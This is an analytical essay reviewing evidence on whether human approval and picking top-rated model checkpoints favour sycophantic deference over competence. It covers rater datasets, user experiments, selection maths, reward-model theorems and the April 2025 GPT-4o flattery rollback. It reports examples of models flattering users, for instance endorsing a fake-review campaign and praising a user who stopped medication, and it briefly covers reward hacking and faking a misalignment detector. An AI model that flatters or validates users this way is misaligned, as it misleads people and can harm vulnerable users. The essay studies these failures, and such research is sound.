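A preference for agreeable replies is harmless if the users are right, so the flags for inappropriate agreement are more direct evidence of whether approval favors deference over competence. The margins for these flags were even smaller: +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement.

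That describes the datasets fairly, but the margins are small partly because raters seldom had to choose between a reply with the flag and one without it. In 80 to 87% of pairs, both replies had the flag or neither did. We can use the published percentages to calculate how raters chose in the remaining pairs, where only one reply agreed inappropriately, and compare this with how they chose when only one reply wrongly challenged a valid claim.

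| Dataset | Preferred the reply that wrongly agreed | Preferred the reply that did not wrongly challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 74% |
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 61% |

The two columns would be similar if raters cared only about agreement, and the first would be well below 50% if they cared only about accuracy and could recognize it. Chatbot Arena voters seem to care about both, since they strongly favored agreement with a user who was right and slightly favored agreement with one who was wrong. The HH-RLHF figures are almost equal, as we would expect if raters like agreement and can't tell whether the user is right.

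These comparisons are rough because the reply that wrongly agreed may have won by being clearer or more detailed, and raters may find a strong challenge to a valid claim more irritating than silence about an invalid one. Still, raters did not favor the reply that avoided inappropriate agreement in any of the three datasets. Raters do not reliably penalize unwarranted agreement, but it decides few comparisons, so it may have little influence on a candidate model's overall win rate during selection.

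The average also hides large differences between kinds of claims. The following margins are for agreeability in general, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
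| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement more strongly on invalid moral or interpersonal claims than on any other kind of claim in the table, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored disagreement on them. The margins on valid claims are not concerning, because agreeing with a valid claim is usually also the better reply.

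In one of the paper's examples of a moral or interpersonal message, a tenant wants to open multiple accounts and destroy their landlord's ratings online because the landlord ignored black mold until the tenant's daughter fell ill. A sycophantic reply sympathizes and treats the campaign as just sharing what happened. A better reply also sympathizes but distinguishes an honest warning to other renters from fake reviews. The results suggest that Chatbot Arena voters would often prefer the sycophantic reply if they had written the message themselves.

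The preference for agreeable replies also varied with how open the user seemed to disagreement, as rated by the grader. Among Chatbot Arena users with valid claims, the margin in favor of the more agreeable reply was +21.8 points for those least open to disagreement and +13.4 for those most open. When users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the margin was −3.5, so voters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. For the same kind of user, the margin was positive in HH-RLHF (+6.7) and Community Alignment (+4.1).

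When unwarranted agreement would do more harm, raters favored agreement less in HH-RLHF but more in Chatbot Arena. The margin fell from 12.5 points at low stakes to 2.9 at high stakes in HH-RLHF, and rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena.

### Why the datasets differ

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how a dataset's creators ask for judgments affects what people reward. A Chatbot Arena voter has asked the question and picks whichever reply they personally like. An annotator for Community Alignment, which aims to capture diverse values, may approach the replies more as a judge than as a customer. Similarly, in job interviews, the targets of ingratiation rated people who practiced it somewhat higher than observers did.

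The results only partly fit that explanation. Chatbot Arena voters are the clearest targets, and their margin on invalid moral claims is by far the largest. But HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers only had to imagine being the user, has a larger overall margin than Chatbot Arena.

Other differences between the datasets could also produce the same pattern. Two replies in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so one may be better in many respects at once. Users' perceptions of themselves are a more common topic in Community Alignment (37% of examples) than in Chatbot Arena (about 10%). The many ties in Community Alignment gave its annotators fewer chances to show a preference.

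The results may also depend on who the raters are. Among annotators in the United States, the Community Alignment margin was +10.1 points on invalid factual claims and +7.0 on invalid claims about the user's own actions or work, but −14.2 on contested claims about the user's self-image. The +10.1 figure comes from 375 pairs. Each annotator's choice yields about three pairs, so the figure probably reflects only about 125 separate choices. That is too few to support a conclusion about Americans, but enough to doubt that Community Alignment's method protects against unwarranted agreement in general.

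Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of annotators as one remedy. Three of them also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best in the comparison of existing datasets. That comparison changes the people, the questions and the replies all at once, so it doesn't test the remedy directly. To do that, researchers would have to show the same pairs of replies to the users who asked the questions and to a broad panel of annotators.

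The grading adds further uncertainty. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other models regrade many of the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs. Any two graders gave the same verdict on which reply was more agreeable, counting ties, in only 54 to 61% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.29 and 0.41. All three graders nevertheless found a positive margin in every dataset. Random grading errors would shrink the measured margins, so raters' real preference for agreement may be somewhat stronger. Errors shared by the graders, such as mistaking a thorough reply for a validating one, could distort the margins in either direction.

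### Experiments with users

Existing preference data can't isolate the effect of agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, came closer to isolating it in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from an online forum whose readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or sided with those readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions.

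In all three experiments, participants rated the affirming replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat and the first imagined-conflict experiment, they also trusted the affirming model 6 to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. The trust measure covered both the model's ability and its integrity, so agreement made the model seem more competent as well as kinder. Some participants described agreeable models as objective or fair.

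Each participant used only one version of the model, as in an A/B test. In the live chat, participants rated the affirming model's quality 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. The paper's confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random user of the affirming model would give a higher rating than a random user of the other model about 59% of the time. The more agreeable reply wins about as often in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, although the methods have little in common.

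Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on rated quality or on the intention to return, and only slightly changed how agreement affected trust in the model's integrity. In this setting, people rewarded a model for taking their side whether or not it sounded friendly. Participants gave higher ratings when told that a human had written the reply, but agreement raised ratings either way.

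People approved of the affirming replies, but those who received them became more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends. In the imagined conflicts, this moved them away from the forum's verdict, an independent though imperfect standard. In the live chats, only the participant had described the conflict, so we can't tell how many of those who became more certain were right.

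The design also leaves open whether people were rewarding agreement or punishing disapproval. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition because they found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. If users mainly dislike criticism, a candidate system that avoids it could win their approval without flattering them.

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"), describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. In it, 438 people each discussed a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's view, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with no special instructions.

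People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot wrote longer replies, developed their thoughts further and felt they had learned more. The popular model's results were similar to the validating chatbot's on attraction, enjoyment and engagement.

If that similarity is real, making today's models more agreeable might gain them little approval on such topics, while making them more challenging would reduce it. Selection on approval would then mostly preserve the current level of deference. But the experiment had only about 146 people per chatbot, so it could have missed a moderate difference. It shows that liking and engagement can diverge, but not which chatbot gave better advice, since longer replies and a feeling of having learned are not the same as better decisions.

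Cheng and colleagues separately tested 11 models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This helps explain why an ordinary chatbot might resemble a validating one, but it does not show that raters' preferences caused the models to affirm users more.

People may also knowingly choose agreement for reasons other than the quality of the advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim (2026) found that most participants who could choose between response styles preferred the sycophantic one, because it made them feel most understood. Feeling understood has some value, and a user who wants company more than advice isn't making a mistake. The choice becomes a problem when a developer treats it as evidence that the model gives good advice.

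In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, participants grew skeptical of a chatbot that shifted its opinions toward theirs and also showered them with compliments and reassurance. Without the compliments, participants noticed the shifts less, and many found the chatbot more authentic when it moved toward their views. Supervisors likewise become suspicious when new employees ingratiate themselves blatantly. Raters may therefore reject the crudest flattery but reward quiet agreement, which is harder to notice and more likely to mislead them.

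### Confidence

Raters may also reward confidence, which often conflicts with deference. Suppose a user blames a bug on the date parser. A confident reply might say flatly that the parser is fine and the program ignores time zones, while a deferential one might apologize twice and say the user may well be right.

One of the 23 features that Sharma and colleagues studied was how authoritative a reply was, meaning confident, commanding or forceful, and possibly without adequate nuance. In some of their robustness checks, this feature predicted raters' choices better than agreement with the user's beliefs did. Hosking and colleagues found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that an answer's assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people perceived in it.

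Raters' preference for confidence could therefore help a model that corrects its users firmly. But it also rewards firmness when the model is wrong, and it puts a model that admits uncertainty at a disadvantage. A confident statement that the user is correct should please raters most, even though it is the worst answer when the user is wrong.

The evidence doesn't settle what happens when raters' preferences for agreement and confidence conflict. Sharma and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature with the others held equal, so their results don't show whether raters prefer a firm correction to a timid agreement in practice. The experiments with users compared agreement with disapproval, but none varied how confident the model sounded. The effect of apology is also unclear. An apology signals respect but draws attention to a failure, and raters could react to either.

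### Agreement and visible obedience

Nearly all of this evidence concerns agreement with what users believe about the world, other people or themselves. The hypothesis also covers visible obedience, such as promising to follow every instruction or describing the work as exactly what the user asked for. Few studies measure how raters respond to visible obedience. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list unwarranted deference, in which a model avoids taking a position by leaving the matter to the user, as one of seven forms of sycophancy, but they report no separate results for it. The features Sharma and colleagues used include politeness and friendliness, but not whether a reply signals obedience.

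Results on beliefs may not extend to obedience. Raters may have better reasons to like obedience, because people generally ask for things they want. The tone experiment gives a slight reason to doubt that displays alone win much approval, but it tested warmth rather than submission.

A direct test could first give raters the same two-line fix for the delivery dates, once with a plain explanation and once with an assurance that the model had followed their instructions exactly. This would measure how much the display of obedience alone affects their preferences. In a second round, the assurance would come with a fix that left part of the job undone. Half of the raters could run the program before choosing, while the rest would see only the reply. This round would measure how much unfinished work the assurance can hide, and how much less it helps when raters can check the work.

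## How choosing the top-rated candidate changes competence and deference

Human raters slightly favor agreement, and the effect of this preference could shrink or grow when a developer keeps the top-rated of several candidates. The change depends on how many candidates there are, how much they differ, and what else raters respond to.

A simple formula combines these factors. Let C be a candidate's competence, D its visible deference and A its average approval, and suppose that

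A = aC + bD + noise

The weights a and b are how much approval rises with each unit of competence and deference, respectively. The noise term covers everything else that affects the score, such as which votes happen to come in or evaluators' liking for bullet points. Nobody has measured a and b for whole models, so the weights below are illustrative.

### What the winner gains

Suppose that all of these quantities follow bell curves and the developer keeps the candidate with the highest A. On average, the winner's approval exceeds the average candidate's by k standard deviations, where k is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

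| Candidates (n) | 2 | 4 | 10 | 27 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

Each extra unit of approval comes with Cov(C, A) / Var(A) extra units of competence on average. The covariance, Cov, is positive if two quantities tend to be high together and zero if they are unrelated. Multiplying the winner's extra approval by this rate gives

expected gain in C = k × Cov(C, A) / sd(A)

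where sd is the standard deviation. The same formula with D in place of C gives the gain in deference.

In the first case, competence and deference are independent, each has a variance of 1, a is 0.5, b is 0.3 and the noise has a variance of 0.66. The variance of approval is then 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.66 = 1. The top-rated of ten candidates gains 1.54 × 0.5 = 0.77 standard deviations of competence and 1.54 × 0.3 = 0.46 of deference. Selecting directly on competence would gain 1.54, so selecting on approval gives half the available gain in competence and also increases deference.

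About two thirds of the winner's lead in approval comes from noise, a quarter from competence and a tenth from deference. If the developer halved the noise variance by collecting more votes, the gains would rise to 0.94 for competence and 0.56 for deference. Their ratio would stay at five to three, because extra votes don't remove a bias that raters share.

The second case changes only the spread of competence, reducing its standard deviation to 0.2. This may describe neighboring checkpoints from one training run, which have learned nearly the same things. Choosing the top-rated candidate now raises competence by only about 0.18 of its own, smaller standard deviation, while deference rises by 0.53. The raters are no more biased than before, but the candidates differ less in competence.

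Whether real checkpoints look like this depends on the kind of training. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the quality of checkpoints saved during reinforcement learning "can vary drastically", which is closer to the first case. Deference may also vary little between neighboring checkpoints. If both traits have a standard deviation of 0.2, the winner gains 0.19 standard deviations in competence and 0.11 in deference, and noise mostly determines which checkpoint wins.

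### Dilution and reversal

In both cases the winner is still more competent than the average candidate, but selecting on approval gains the developer less competence than they could have had. It would be worse if the winner were less competent than average, because the developer would then do better by picking a candidate at random.

In the third case, selection can lower competence. Both traits again have a variance of 1, and r is the correlation between them across candidates. The gain in competence is proportional to a + br, and the gain in deference to b + ar. Competence falls only if a + br is negative. This requires r to be negative, meaning that more deferential candidates tend to be less competent. Since r cannot go below −1, it also requires b to be greater than a, meaning that raters reward deference more than competence.

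With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, competence rises whatever the correlation r between competence and deference. Deference falls if r is below −0.6, because the raters favor competence more strongly than deference.

The requirement that b exceed a applies only when the two traits vary equally. If competence has a standard deviation of 0.2 and deference has one of 1, a correlation below −1/3 is enough for reversal, even with the original weights. Both dilution and reversal are therefore easier when candidates are nearly equal in competence, although the loss is small because the candidates differ so little.

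The table gives the winner's expected gain in each trait among ten candidates, measured in that trait's standard deviations. The noise variance is 0.66 throughout.

| Weights | Spread of competence | Correlation r | Competence | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0.3 | 1 | 0 | +0.77 | +0.46 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.3 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.93 | +0.79 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.3 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.58 | +0.08 |
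| a = 0.5, b = 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.18 | +0.53 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.09 | +0.45 |
| a = 0.3, b = 0.6 | 1 | −0.7 | −0.20 | +0.65 |

The weights probably differ between tasks. On questions that raters can't check, as in Prendergast's model, the weight a may be close to zero, and then any negative correlation between the traits is enough to cause a reversal.

Research on reward models has found that selecting for a higher score can dilute gains in true reward or make true reward fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) considered a score that equals the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed, each extra point of score adds, on average, Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)) points of true reward. In this case selection only dilutes the gains, and average true reward never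 falls however hard a developer selects.

In their experiments, the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score first rose and then declined, which independent noise alone would not explain. The experiments did not measure competence or deference. Because the large model was itself a stand-in for approval, they show that optimizing for imitated approval can lower the approval being imitated.

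### From rater bias to agreeing answers

Shapira and colleagues proved results with a similar structure for individual answers. Their candidates are a model's possible answers to one prompt, and the trait is whether an answer agrees with a false belief the user holds.

They begin with an idealized form of training. It multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is now the answer's reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β is the pressure, meaning how strongly training favors high rewards over staying close to the original model. Theorem 1 gives the effect:

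change in rate of agreement = Cov(agreement, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

The covariance and the average are computed over the original model's answers, so agreement increases exactly when its agreeing answers tend to have larger exponential weights.

For example, suppose a user wrongly blames the date parser, and the original model agrees in 20% of its answers. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward 0.2 higher than every correction, so raters would prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2β). With β = 1, the rate of agreement rises from 20% to 23%. With β = 10, it reaches 65%, so a slight preference among raters can lead the model to agree in most of its answers when β is large.

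The result also depends on how often the model agrees before training. A model that initially agrees in 1% of its answers reaches only 7% at β = 10, and one that never agrees stays at zero. In this idealization, training amplifies behavior the model already shows but cannot introduce new behavior.

Theorem 2 covers weak pressure, where the exponential is nearly a straight line. The direction of the change then depends only on whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

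Theorem 3 gives the corresponding result for best-of-N. Let U be an answer's rank by reward, expressed as the share of the model's answers that score no higher. Then

change in rate of agreement = N × Cov(agreement, U^(N−1))

If 20% of answers agree with the user and they fill the top fifth of the ranking, best-of-4 selection returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the four candidates agrees, which happens 1 − 0.8^4 = 59% of the time. If agreeing answers are spread evenly through the ranking, the rate stays at 20%. If they fill the bottom fifth, it drops to 0.2%.

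Under strong selection, extreme scores can matter more than average scores. Suppose that half of a model's answers agree with the user and each scores 1. The other half correct the user; 90% of these corrections score 0, and 10% are so well argued that they score 5. Agreement has the higher average score, 1 against 0.5, and best-of-2 raises its share from 50% to 70%. But best-of-50 lowers it to 8%, because 50 answers nearly always include a correction that scores 5. The reverse can happen if a few agreeing answers score extremely well. So the effect of mild selection does not always predict the effect of strong selection, even in direction.

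#### The condition on raters

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs, can train a reward model to score one kind higher than the other. For each mixed pair, they calculate the log-odds that the raters whose choices trained the model prefer the agreeing answer, then average the results. By Theorem 4, when the reward model's formula can represent the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers get the higher average reward if and only if this average is positive.

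Agreement can win most votes even when the reward model favors correction on average. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine tenths of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where agreeing is absurd. Agreement wins 54% of all votes, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model favors correction on average. A developer who counts votes could therefore draw the opposite conclusion from one who averages predicted rewards, even with the same raters.

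Theorem 5 covers Bradley-Terry reward models that fit the raters imperfectly. If a model's predicted probabilities for mixed pairs are off by ε on average, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, a positive reward gap is guaranteed once the average log-odds exceed ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, this threshold is 0.22, equivalent to raters preferring agreement about 56% of the time. That is close to the preference strength measured in human data, so small errors in a reward model could cancel or add to a bias of that size.

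#### The test on reward models

Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models favor agreement. They used factual questions in which the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, and conversations in which the user challenges the model's first answer. One user, for example, asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and suggests that it does. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

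Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models of different sizes and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to another model's answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell where correction did.

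This confirms that the average gap predicts the direction of selection in practice, even though extreme scores could have complicated the result. It is weaker evidence about human bias, because the same kind of reward score both sorted the prompts and picked the winners. The agreeing and correcting answers also came from different instructions and may have differed in tone, so the scores may partly reflect an encouraging style. The reward models had at most about 7 billion parameters, while companies often use larger, private ones.

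The test also gives less reason for concern about choosing between whole models than about choosing between individual answers. A developer who compares average scores includes both the 60 to 70% of prompts where correction scores higher and the minority where agreement does. A candidate that always corrected these errors would therefore beat one that always agreed, unless the score gaps were much larger on the minority. However, when Shapira and colleagues compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, the trained version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. They compared only one pair of models and did not isolate the cause of the increase.

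### A few checkpoints compared with a training run

Choosing among checkpoints applies much less pressure than training does. One way to measure pressure is the KL divergence, which expresses how far a new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. Gao and colleagues use the standard formula for best-of-n,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes as an upper bound. For n = 10 it gives 1.40. A developer who picks one of ten checkpoints makes a single choice, so this limit covers all of the model's behavior at once. A system that applies best-of-10 to each of 1,000 answers can move by that much on every answer.

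Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from the original than best-of-n can, because each step starts from the model the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that it used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to over-optimize. They caution that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, since it also rises when a model changes in ways that don't affect its reward.

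More selection pressure has diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that a KL budget of K can raise the true reward by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of reward among possible answers. For the best of ten, this ceiling is 1.67σ, slightly above the 1.54σ in the selection formula. A second ceiling grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the amount of preference data. Their scaling law closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, and they liken the process to choosing among normally distributed candidates using noisy feedback. The selection formula is therefore a reasonable first approximation to training too, although these experiments did not separate competence from deference.

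Another reason to expect small effects from choosing checkpoints is that a checkpoint's score is an average over many prompts, so two checkpoints usually differ less than two individual answers do. A model may flatter one user and correct the next, and training can push it toward flattery in every conversation. Choosing between two checkpoints that flatter users about equally often changes little.

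The methods differ most when a behavior is rare. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers but overrates a few bad ones. Suppose that a model produces extravagant flattery in one answer out of 1,000, and the judge scores that answer one point above all the others. A developer who reads 100 of the model's answers has a 90% chance of seeing no such flattery. Best-of-10 raises the flattery rate to about 1%, and training with β = 10 raises it to 96%. Choosing among ten checkpoints that all flatter at the original rate leaves it unchanged.

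Dandapanthula and colleagues used labeled samples to correct the judge in experiments on clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task. Labeling ordinary samples did not solve the problem, but they reduced it by labeling samples chosen to cover what the optimized model might produce.

#### Whether selection is only a gentler kind of training

The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that the two differ in kind. In its example, 10% of training methods yield an aligned model, one that has the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If a developer discards models that fail and tries another method until one passes, the chance that the survivor is aligned is

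(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If the developer instead trains each model to pass, and the test is easy to fake, passing stops being evidence of alignment and the chance that a model is aligned stays near 10%. Training can produce models that pass for other reasons, whereas selection preserves whatever relationship the test had with alignment among the candidates.

The same argument applies to approval if we replace alignment with competence. When candidates haven't been trained to please raters, raters may like a model because it is competent. After heavy training on approval, the remaining differences in approval may have more to do with style and agreement. In the selection formula, a would then be lower and b higher in the next round of selection.

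The argument has limits, some of which the post acknowledges. Developers use the scores of earlier candidates to decide what to try next, which makes selection more like training. A weak test also helps little. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, selection raises the chance of choosing an aligned model to about 2%. The reply *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* objects to treating training and validation measures as entirely separate, and argues that some measures are more useful in training while others are better kept for validation.

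The effects of selection also add up if each winner becomes the starting point for the next set of candidates, as in the development of Meta's AI characters. In the first case above, five rounds would add 5 × 0.46 = 2.3 standard deviations of deference and 3.85 of competence, if every round produced new variation of the same size. Variation in competence may be harder to produce as a model improves, in which case later rounds would look more like the second case.

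#### How much training changes sycophancy

Measured effects of training are smaller than the examples with β = 10 might suggest. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models before and after preference training, the stage that teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. They used three sycophancy benchmarks, covering factual answers under pressure, opinions, and social advice. Sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and fell or stayed the same in the other five. Averaging their published figures over all nine gives an increase of about 0.3 points.

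Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately tried to increase sycophancy. They searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that made an automated judge favor sycophantic answers, then trained a small model for 1,000 steps on grading instructions that emphasized these values. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than a model trained on instructions that suppressed them. For values sampled at random, this difference was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

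If whole training stages change sycophancy by a few points, choosing among similar checkpoints may well change it less. But these results come from particular models and training data. Candidates trained on different preference data could differ more than neighboring checkpoints from one run, and selection could then have a larger effect.

Best-of-N selection does not necessarily encourage cheating either. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) examined 2,300 successful attempts at computer tasks for reward hacking, or passing the test by a shortcut instead of doing the task. A judge flagged 0.7% of the attempts with selection and 0.9% of those without it. Raters who see only a reply are easier to satisfy than the automatic tests in this study, so the result may not hold for selection on approval.

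### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have chosen whole checkpoints by human approval and then measured how the choice changed both competence and deference. In the nearest test with human votes, Singh and colleagues entered two copies of the same model in Chatbot Arena under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. On the Arena's scale, a 17-point difference means the higher-rated model should win about 52% of the time. The uncertainty in each score was about 20 points, so chance explains the gap.

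They also entered two versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release by internal measures. These scored 1059 and 1097, which implies that the second would win about 55% of comparisons with the first. Voters may well have preferred the second version, but the study does not show whether it was more accurate, more agreeable or better in some other way.

*Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (Zeng, Yang and Yang, 2026) measured both competence and deference, but it studied the selection of training examples, not finished models. Keeping the tenth of the data with the best quality scores gave a task score of 71.6, compared with 67.9 for a random tenth. It also raised the rate of sycophantic errors from 24.7 to 26.8. The selected examples agreed with the user's premise 1.22 times as often as the full set did. This resembles the first case, in which selection on a general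 measure of quality improves competence and also increases deference somewhat. The overall change in behavior was largest when the researchers kept the smallest share of the data, as we would expect if stricter selection has stronger side effects.

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) comes closer in method. It ranked checkpoints by sycophancy, excluded those that gave poor answers, and only then measured how often the chosen ones refused requests. To test the third link, researchers could rank checkpoints by human approval in the same way, then measure accuracy and sycophancy on prompts the raters never saw.

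In the first case, such a study would need about 35 separate sets of ten candidates to reliably detect the expected gain of 0.46, because the winner's deference varies so much from one set to the next. Measuring the correlation between approval and deference across all candidates would take fewer, about 85 if the true value is 0.3. These candidates would have to come from many different training runs, because neighboring checkpoints are too similar to count as independent.

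## Release decisions that rested on user approval

Without a controlled experiment on whole checkpoints, the available evidence comes from a few real releases in which users' reactions played a part. Companies disclose little about such decisions. The best-documented case is from April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days.

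### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. OpenAI says that for each update, its researchers tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. Training used several reward signals, covering whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. The relative weights of these signals shaped the model's behavior.

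The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI initially judged that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

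A made-up example shows how changes that are acceptable on their own can cause a problem when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 above a flattering answer, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 0.5 above the correction. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user feedback has a weight of 0.2, the correction leads by 0.14. Two separate changes each shift 0.1 of the weight to user feedback. With either change alone, the correction still leads by 0.06. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, so training pushes the model toward flattery.

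There were several candidates, although OpenAI's account describes only one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers created many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. The company chose the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and A/B tested them with users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

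The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then gave HH a vibe check and thought it felt off, because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. That discussion may never have made it into the formal test results, but it suggests that more people at the company recognized the problem than OpenAI's account implies.

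OpenAI's release process did not test for sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to counter good evaluation results and favorable A/B tests. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a more serious case, in which ChatGPT told a user it was proud of them after they reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about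 24 hours.

#### The fault in training and the fault in selection

In training, OpenAI gave users' clicks too much influence. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. In selection, OpenAI made the mistake of letting the A/B results outweigh the testers' doubts. Either mistake could have occurred without the other, since a company can train a flattering candidate and then reject it, or train on good signals and still pick the most flattering of several candidates.

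OpenAI could have kept GG, the version already in use, but user approval tipped the decision toward HH, a noticeably more sycophantic model. We know less about how HH beat the other finalists, because no published account describes how sycophantic they were. If all the finalists had learned from the same clicks, HH may have been about as sycophantic as the others, and the A/B test may have added little to the effect of training.

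HH also isn't a simple case of deference beating competence, because only the versions with the best intelligence and safety scores reached the A/B test. Such a filter guarantees a minimum of competence without limiting deference, and it leaves little difference in competence for users to reward. If test scores follow a bell curve and a developer keeps the top fifth of candidates, the spread of scores among those kept falls by more than half. Under the selection formula, deference and noise then decide most of the outcome.

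Offline tests protect only the kinds of competence they cover. OpenAI's tests covered areas such as math, coding and chat performance. A model that endorses the idea of a soggy cereal cafe shows a lack of competence as well as flattery, but it can still score well on math.

Some of the flattery may have come from the system message rather than from the reward signals or the choice of candidate. Georgetown Law quotes a post by Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behavior. OpenAI has not published how much each cause contributed.

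One possible reason that people in the A/B test liked a model the public mocked is that flattery pleases at first but becomes tiresome with repetition. OpenAI hinted at this in its first statement when it said it did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Another possible reason is that the loudest critics were not typical users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the backlash to OpenAI's "most vocal users", and average approval may have remained high throughout. The A/B results could settle this, but OpenAI has released no figures from them.

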